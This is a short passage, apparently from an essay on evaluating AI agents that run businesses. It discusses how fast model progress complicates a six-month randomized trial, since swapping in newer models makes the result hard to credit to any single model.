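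Random assignment can't solve the problem that AI models go out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will roughly triple during a six-month trial. The testers could give the agents each new model as it comes out, as a real owner probably would. The trial would then measure how well it works to leave a business to the best available AI, but the testers couldn't credit the result to any one model.
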